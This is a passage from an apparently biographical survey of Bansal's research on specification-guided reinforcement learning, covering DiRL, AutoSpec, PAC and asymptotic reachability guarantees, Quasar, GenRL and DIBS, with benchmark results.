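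The comparison supports splitting up the task, since several of the other methods could also track which subtasks the agent had completed. TLTL could not, which put it at a disadvantage on most of these tasks. The rooms also suit DiRL because the specifications include useful intermediate destinations.

### Coarse specifications and AutoSpec

A specification can be logically correct and still give DiRL too little guidance. Suppose an intermediate region includes a trap from which the agent cannot continue. The policy for the first edge succeeds as soon as the agent enters the region, even if the agent enters the trap. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma call such specifications coarse in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) and propose AutoSpec, a tool that repairs them.

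AutoSpec runs on top of an algorithm such as DiRL. When the policy for an edge succeeds too rarely, it examines sample runs and tries up to four repairs in order:

1. Shrink the target region to the part that the agent actually reaches, and exclude places where runs became unsafe.
2. Add a waypoint halfway along the successful runs.
3. Restrict the starting region to positions from which the agent tends to succeed.
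4. Add a detour through another region in the graph.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run satisfying the repaired specification also satisfies the original. The agent therefore cannot succeed by solving an easier task, though a repair may rule out some valid solutions.

In one environment with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success probability from near zero to about 60 percent. With randomly generated walls and regions, AutoSpec raised the probability from about 20 to about 60 percent and the average running time from 240 to 390 seconds. These results are far below the 99 percent threshold the experiments set for each edge, but they show how much DiRL can depend on the choice of regions. AutoSpec also needs some successful runs to learn from. When Ambadkar and colleagues combined it with another algorithm, LSTS, the agent never completed some edges, so AutoSpec could not repair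 them.

### Several agents with different goals

The team also returned to Nash equilibria, the subject of Bansal's master's thesis, but now the agents have to learn their strategies. *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent its own SPECTRL specification and defines social welfare as the agents' average probability of success. The algorithm first learns cooperative policies for different groups of agents and ranks them by welfare. It then checks whether any agent could gain more than a small amount by deviating while all the others try to punish it. If none could, the algorithm returns the policies and the punishments. Each run has a fixed length, which makes possible a PAC guarantee that, with high probability, anything the algorithm returns is an approximate equilibrium.

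In their main example, four cars approach an intersection with conflicting goals. Three could succeed if the black car stayed still, but the black car can do better by moving into a gap in the traffic, so the algorithm rejects that plan and finds an equilibrium in which two cars succeed. The algorithm achieved an average welfare of 0.49, compared with 0.45 for a method that estimates the transition probabilities first and 0.11 for one that trains the agents in parallel. It does not guarantee the highest possible welfare. In a variant of the example, three cars can succeed in equilibrium if one waits in the intersection for the others to catch up, but the algorithm does not evaluate that plan and returns an equilibrium in which only two succeed.

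### Keynote, tutorials and magazine article

Bansal presented the impossibility results and DiRL in a keynote at the Static Analysis Symposium (SAS) in December 2022. In 2023 all four researchers gave a tutorial at AAAI on specification languages, practical algorithms and the limits on what algorithms can guarantee. According to its web page, the relevant research was scattered across conferences on formal methods, machine learning and robotics, and the tutorial brought it together for AI researchers.

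In 2025, Jothimurugan and three colleagues wrote a tutorial, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, for NeuS, a conference on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Bansal also gave an invited tutorial that year at ETAPS, a group of European software conferences. In February 2026, the four published an article with the same title as the NeuS tutorial in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

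## Georgia Tech since 2023: learning guarantees and generalization

Bansal was one of six new faculty members in the School of Computer Science for the 2022–2023 academic year, according to Georgia Tech's *School Welcomes New Faculty Members*. She lists three research directions on her homepage: formal methods for reinforcement learning, reactive synthesis from high-level specifications, and symbolic quantitative reasoning. Most of her group's papers since she joined are in the first.

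Several short statements connect this work to AI safety. In her 2021 Rising Stars entry, Bansal wrote that her goal was to use formal methods to design, develop and deploy "safe AI systems". At Georgia Tech, she and her group, BansalLab, describe their aim as trustworthy AI. A 2024 paper on generalization names military use as a potential harm, and its 2026 sequel calls for careful validation and conservative safety checks before anyone uses the method on physical systems. In their 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Palasamudram and colleagues write that they want to advance trustworthy machine learning. They know of no immediate societal consequences of their theoretical results and do not single out any possible later ones.

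### PAC guarantees with a limit on distance

The impossibility results from Penn rule out a PAC guarantee for reachability when the learner knows nothing about the transition probabilities. Other researchers had obtained guarantees by assuming some knowledge of the environment, such as its smallest nonzero transition probability. In *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) instead let the user limit how long successful runs may take.

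Their measure is the expected conditional distance (ECD). For each run, let Len be the number of steps before the first visit to a target state, or 0 if the run never reaches one. The ECD of a policy is the expected value of Len over all its runs, including failed ones, despite the word "conditional". In the small warehouse, the lane policy takes one step to enter the lane and an average of 20 more to reach the station, so its ECD is 21. The crossing policy succeeds in one step half the time, and its failed runs count as 0, so its ECD is 0.5.

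Given a limit ℓ, the algorithm looks for a policy whose success probability is within ε of the best that any policy with an ECD of at most ℓ can achieve. If ℓ is at least 21, the lane policy is within the limit, and the result is an ordinary PAC guarantee. If ℓ is 10, the lane policy exceeds the limit, so the algorithm may return a policy that succeeds less often and still meet the guarantee.

If a policy's ECD is at most ℓ, the probability that it first reaches the target after step 4ℓ/ε is at most ε/4, so the algorithm can ignore everything after that step with little loss of accuracy. For ℓ = 21 and ε = 0.1, the cutoff is 840 steps. The limit also resolves the problem of the two nearly identical warehouses from the impossibility proof. If a door opens once in ten million steps, a policy that waits for it has an ECD of about ten million, and a user who sets ℓ to 1,000 isn't asking for that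 policy.

To find a policy, the algorithm tries every action many times in each state it has a reasonable chance of reaching in time. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting and then plans with the estimates. For n states and |A| actions, the number of samples grows as n⁶|A|ℓ³/ε⁶, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is polynomial, but the expression comes to about 76 trillion even for a warehouse with four places, two actions, ℓ = 21 and ε = 0.1. Svoboda and colleagues report no experiments.

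They also prove that the number of samples must depend on the ECD. If a long corridor leads to a fork with the target on one side and a trap on the other, the learner can only guess which way to turn until it reaches the fork, so the number of wrong policies it outputs grows in proportion to the corridor's expected length. A small environment can still have a very large ECD. A robot that must win 19 coin flips in a row, starting again after every loss, needs more than a million steps on average in an environment with only 20 states.

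Svoboda and colleagues stress that choosing ℓ requires no assumption about the environment. The guarantee does not need one, but a user who wants the best policy overall still has to know that ℓ is large enough. A bad guess does less harm than in the older approach, where overestimating the smallest transition probability voids the guarantee. Choosing ℓ too low only weakens the standard that the policy has to meet. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) extends the ECD to two-player games, again by reducing the task to one with a deadline.

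### Optimal policies after a finite stage

An asymptotic guarantee needs neither a distance limit nor a known probability, but it does not give a fixed number of samples that will suffice. Le and colleagues obtained such a guarantee for LTL in 2024 by translating specifications into long-run average rewards. Palasamudram and colleagues instead work directly with reachability, using an algorithm that guesses the smallest nonzero transition probability and keeps lowering the guess.

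The algorithm runs in stages. At stage k, it sets the guessed probability, the tolerated error and the tolerated chance of failure each to 1/2ᵏ. It then simulates many runs, adds the results to its model of the environment and outputs the best policy for that model.

The smallest probability in the warehouse is 0.05. The guess is 0.0625 at stage 4, which is too high, and about 0.031 at stage 5, which is low enough. From stage 5 on, with enough simulations, each stage k has a PAC guarantee that its policy is within 1/2ᵏ of optimal, with a chance of failure of at most 1/2ᵏ.

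The algorithm considers only policies that always choose the same action in the same state. A finite MDP has finitely many such policies, so there is a gap between the best success probability and the next best. In the warehouse, the gap between the lane and the crossing is 0.5. If the tolerated error is smaller than the gap, any near-optimal policy is optimal.

A stage can still fail by chance, but the probability is at most 1/32 at stage 5, 1/64 at stage 6 and so on, and these bounds add up to 1/16. Because the sum is finite, the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability one, only finitely many stages fail. After the last failure, every policy is optimal. Under an ordinary asymptotic guarantee, the policies could keep improving forever without any of them being optimal.

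The user cannot tell when the last failure has happened, because that depends on the unknown probabilities. If the robot got through the lane only once in ten thousand steps, the guess would not be low enough until stage 14. Palasamudram and colleagues derive a minimum size for the gap, but it can be far smaller than the actual gap. For the original warehouse, the minimum is about 10⁻²⁸, and using it would delay the guarantee from stage 5 to stage 94.

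The algorithm also has to handle end components, which are parts of an MDP where an agent can remain forever. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the success probability from each state and tightens them by value iteration. Suppose the robot can shuttle between two parking bays from which it can never reach the station. These bays form an end component. Their upper bounds both start at 1, and each keeps the other at 1, although the true value is 0. The algorithm merges each maximal end component (one not contained in a larger one) into a single state. Before it treats a region as closed, it tries the actions there often enough to make a missed exit unlikely. At stage 5, 99 percent confidence requires 146 tries per action.

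Palasamudram and colleagues tested a version with practical adjustments on nine models from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a standard collection, running it ten times on each. The learned policies' success probability settled at a median of stage 2. On Dining Philosophers, a classic problem about processes that compete for shared resources, it also settled at stage 2, but the value bounds began to converge only around stage 16. The researchers could tell that the early policies were optimal because they knew the best achievable probability, but a user with only the bounds would have had to wait much longer to know this.

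### Quasar

A method that builds a model may have to store a number for every combination of state, action and next state. With 10,000 states and five actions, that is up to 500 million numbers. In 2026, Bansal and her master's student Lu-Chin Chang introduced Quasar, which needs one value and one counter for each state and action, or 100,000 numbers in this example. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, adapt Q-learning, a classic algorithm that learns the value of each action without estimating transition probabilities. After taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, Quasar makes this update:

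Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the step size α shrinks each time the learner repeats an action in the same state. The value is fixed at 1 for target states and at 0 for other states where a run ends.

Standard Q-learning multiplies the maximum by the discount factor γ, and the usual convergence proof relies on γ to shrink the errors. Reachability has no discount, so Chang and Bansal use the expected time to termination instead. Let T(s) be the longest expected time, over all policies, until a run from state s ends. They divide the error in each state by T(s). An update with exact probabilities then multiplies the largest of these scaled errors by at most 1 − 1/T, where T is the largest T(s). In the warehouse T is 21, so the factor is about 0.95. The algorithm doesn't need the value of T, and a further argument shows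 that the random errors from sampling average out.

In practice, the order of the updates matters greatly. Suppose the robot enters the lane, stays there for one step and reaches the station on the next. The step size is 1 for an action's first update and 1/2 for its second. After this single trip, updating in the order of events gives waiting in the lane a value of 0.5 and entering it a value of 0, while updating backward from the station gives both the correct value of 1.

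Chang and Bansal tested both versions and the stage-based method on the same nine benchmarks, with five runs each and a limit of 36 hours. They measured how many samples each method needed before its estimate of the success probability from the start stayed within 0.01 of the true value. The median results for five of the benchmarks are:

| Benchmark | True value | Quasar, backward | Quasar, forward | Stage-based method |
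|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 1 | 5 | 147 | 28 million |
| rabin.3 | 1 | 7 | 3.2 million | 930 million |
| firewire | 1 | 215 | not reached | not reached |
| pacman | 0.551 | 10,000 | 15 million | not reached |
| csma | 0.5 | 10 million | not reached | not reached |

The backward version converged on all nine benchmarks, while the stage-based method kept its error below 0.01 on only two. Quasar's very small sample counts come from the six benchmarks with a true value of 1, where one successful run can carry the correct value back to the start.

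These figures compare value estimates, not policies. For the stage-based method, Chang and Bansal used the midpoint between its two bounds, although the earlier experiments had shown that its policies can be optimal long before the bounds converge. Quasar's estimate can be right while its policy is wrong. If the robot happens to get through the crossing on its first trip in the warehouse, Quasar correctly gives the dock a value of 1, but its policy is then to take the crossing, which fails half the time. More samples will fix the policy, but the table doesn't show how many are needed.

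The guarantee covers only MDPs with no end components among the states where a run continues, because an agent that can stay somewhere forever makes T infinite. Three of the nine benchmarks, csma, pacman and zeroconf, have such components, so Chang and Bansal merged the components before learning. Merging requires knowing which transitions are possible, which a learner in a new environment would first have to find out. Chang and Bansal call extending the guarantee to arbitrary MDPs the most pressing next step. Zeroconf is also a very weak test, because its true value is about 0.00002 and Quasar's initial estimate of 0 is already within the margin.

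Chang and Bansal write that the stage-based method reduces reachability to average reward. But Palasamudram and colleagues, including Bansal, present it as requiring no conversion to rewards, and their algorithm does compute success probabilities directly from its model. The phrase "average reward" fits the method of Le and colleagues instead.

### Generalizing to related tasks

These guarantees all concern a single task, and an agent usually has to train again when the task changes. With her doctoral student Vignesh Subramanian and Subhajit Roy of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur, Bansal has studied families of tasks that change in a regular way. Their main example is a robot arm that moves a tower to a new place one block at a time. Each move has the same specification, but the old tower is now a block shorter and the new one a block taller, so the arm has to move a little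 differently.

Subramanian, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications*, train on a few such tasks and learn a rule that turns the policy for one task into the policy for the next. They published the work at the verification conference ATVA in 2025. Each policy is a neural network, and in their experiments the rule changes every weight w separately:

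new w = κ₁ × old w + κ₀

Every weight has its own κ₁ and κ₀. If a weight starts at 0.5, with κ₁ = 1.2 and κ₀ = 0.1, it becomes 0.7 for the second task and 0.94 for the third. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a policy for any later task without more training. The method, GenRL, splits specifications into subtasks as DiRL does and learns a separate rule for each subtask. If the specification offers a choice of routes, GenRL also learns where in the family of tasks to switch routes, because neighboring tasks can need quite different ones.

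GenRL trained on moving the top four blocks of an eight-block tower, then moved the other four as well. PSMP, an earlier method for repetitive tasks, failed to move all eight, as did three versions of GenRL that learn one policy for the whole family of tasks. In the navigation tests, a task counted as solved if the policy succeeded in more than 90 percent of 1,000 runs. When only the starting point moved, GenRL solved ten unseen tasks and the best competing method solved three. When the starting point and goal moved together, PSMP solved eight and GenRL solved four, because the tasks were almost identical and one policy could handle many of them.

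GenRL learns its rule from the combined rewards of all the training tasks, and these rewards conflict more as tasks are added. In the sequel, *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications*, Subramanian, Roy and Bansal (2026) instead train one policy per task and then fit the rule so that its policies imitate the trained ones. Two good policies for similar tasks can have very different weights, which no simple rule could connect. Their method, DIBS, therefore penalizes each policy for differing too much from the one before. Without the penalty, the best result in a drone simulation fell from 26 unseen tasks to 3.

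Across all tests, with a simulated car, robot arm and two drone models, DIBS solved 6.19 times as large a share of the unseen tasks as GenRL and 3.04 times as large a share as the closest of four other methods, which included the meta-learning methods MAML and VariBAD. However, the training tasks always included the first and last in the family, so every unseen task lay between two that DIBS had trained on. GenRL's tower test was harder in this respect because all the unseen blocks were lower than those it had trained on. Subramanian and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees for GenRL to future work.

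In *SpecRLBench*, Guo, Işik and colleagues (2026) at Boston University tested five other methods on formulas like those used in training and on unfamiliar ones. In a grid world of letters, the success rate fell from 91 to 79 percent on unfamiliar formulas for RAD-embeddings, from 83 to 70 percent for DeepLTL and from 59 to 1 percent for LTL2Action. The rate for GenZ-LTL, which the Boston group developed, fell only from 98 to 94 percent. GenZ-LTL pursues one subgoal at a time, so its result fits the evidence from DiRL that splitting up a task helps. The benchmark did not include GenRL or DIBS, which keep the formula and change the locations, so it does not independently test either.

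### Verification and synthesis

Bansal has also continued the line of work that led to Lisa. *Model-Checking Strategies From Synthesis over Finite-Horizon Tasks*, which she wrote with Yong Li, Lucas Tabajara, Vardi and Andrew Wells, won the best paper award at ATVA 2023. It is about verifying the strategies that synthesis produces for tasks that end. At FMCAD 2024, a conference on formal methods in design, she, Li and the undergraduate Yash Kankariya presented a paper on converting LTLf formulas into deterministic automata piece by piece. With Ramneet Singh, a student at IIT Delhi, she developed INTERLEAVE, a symbolic algorithm for finding the maximal end components of an MDP, and presented it at CAV 2025. Both verification tools and the learning algorithms need to find these components because value iteration can get stuck in them.

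### Group, teaching and funding

Bansal's curriculum vitae lists one current doctoral student, Subramanian, and five master's students, including Palasamudram and Chang. The other three work on formalizing proofs about reinforcement learning, translating natural language into specifications, and certifying learned policies. She co-advises the certification project with S. Akshay of IIT Bombay. She has taught Automata and Complexity three times, as well as graduate courses on logic in computer science and on formal methods in reinforcement learning.

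An Amazon Research Award from the fall 2024 cycle gave her $40,000 in cash and $20,000 in cloud computing credits, and helped fund the ICML 2026 paper and DIBS. A joint grant with Akshay provided one million rupees, about $12,000, for a collaboration between IIT Bombay and Georgia Tech during 2024. In December 2024 she gave a keynote on reinforcement learning from logical specifications at FSTTCS, a conference on software technology and theoretical computer science, and in May 2025 she presented her ETAPS tutorial.
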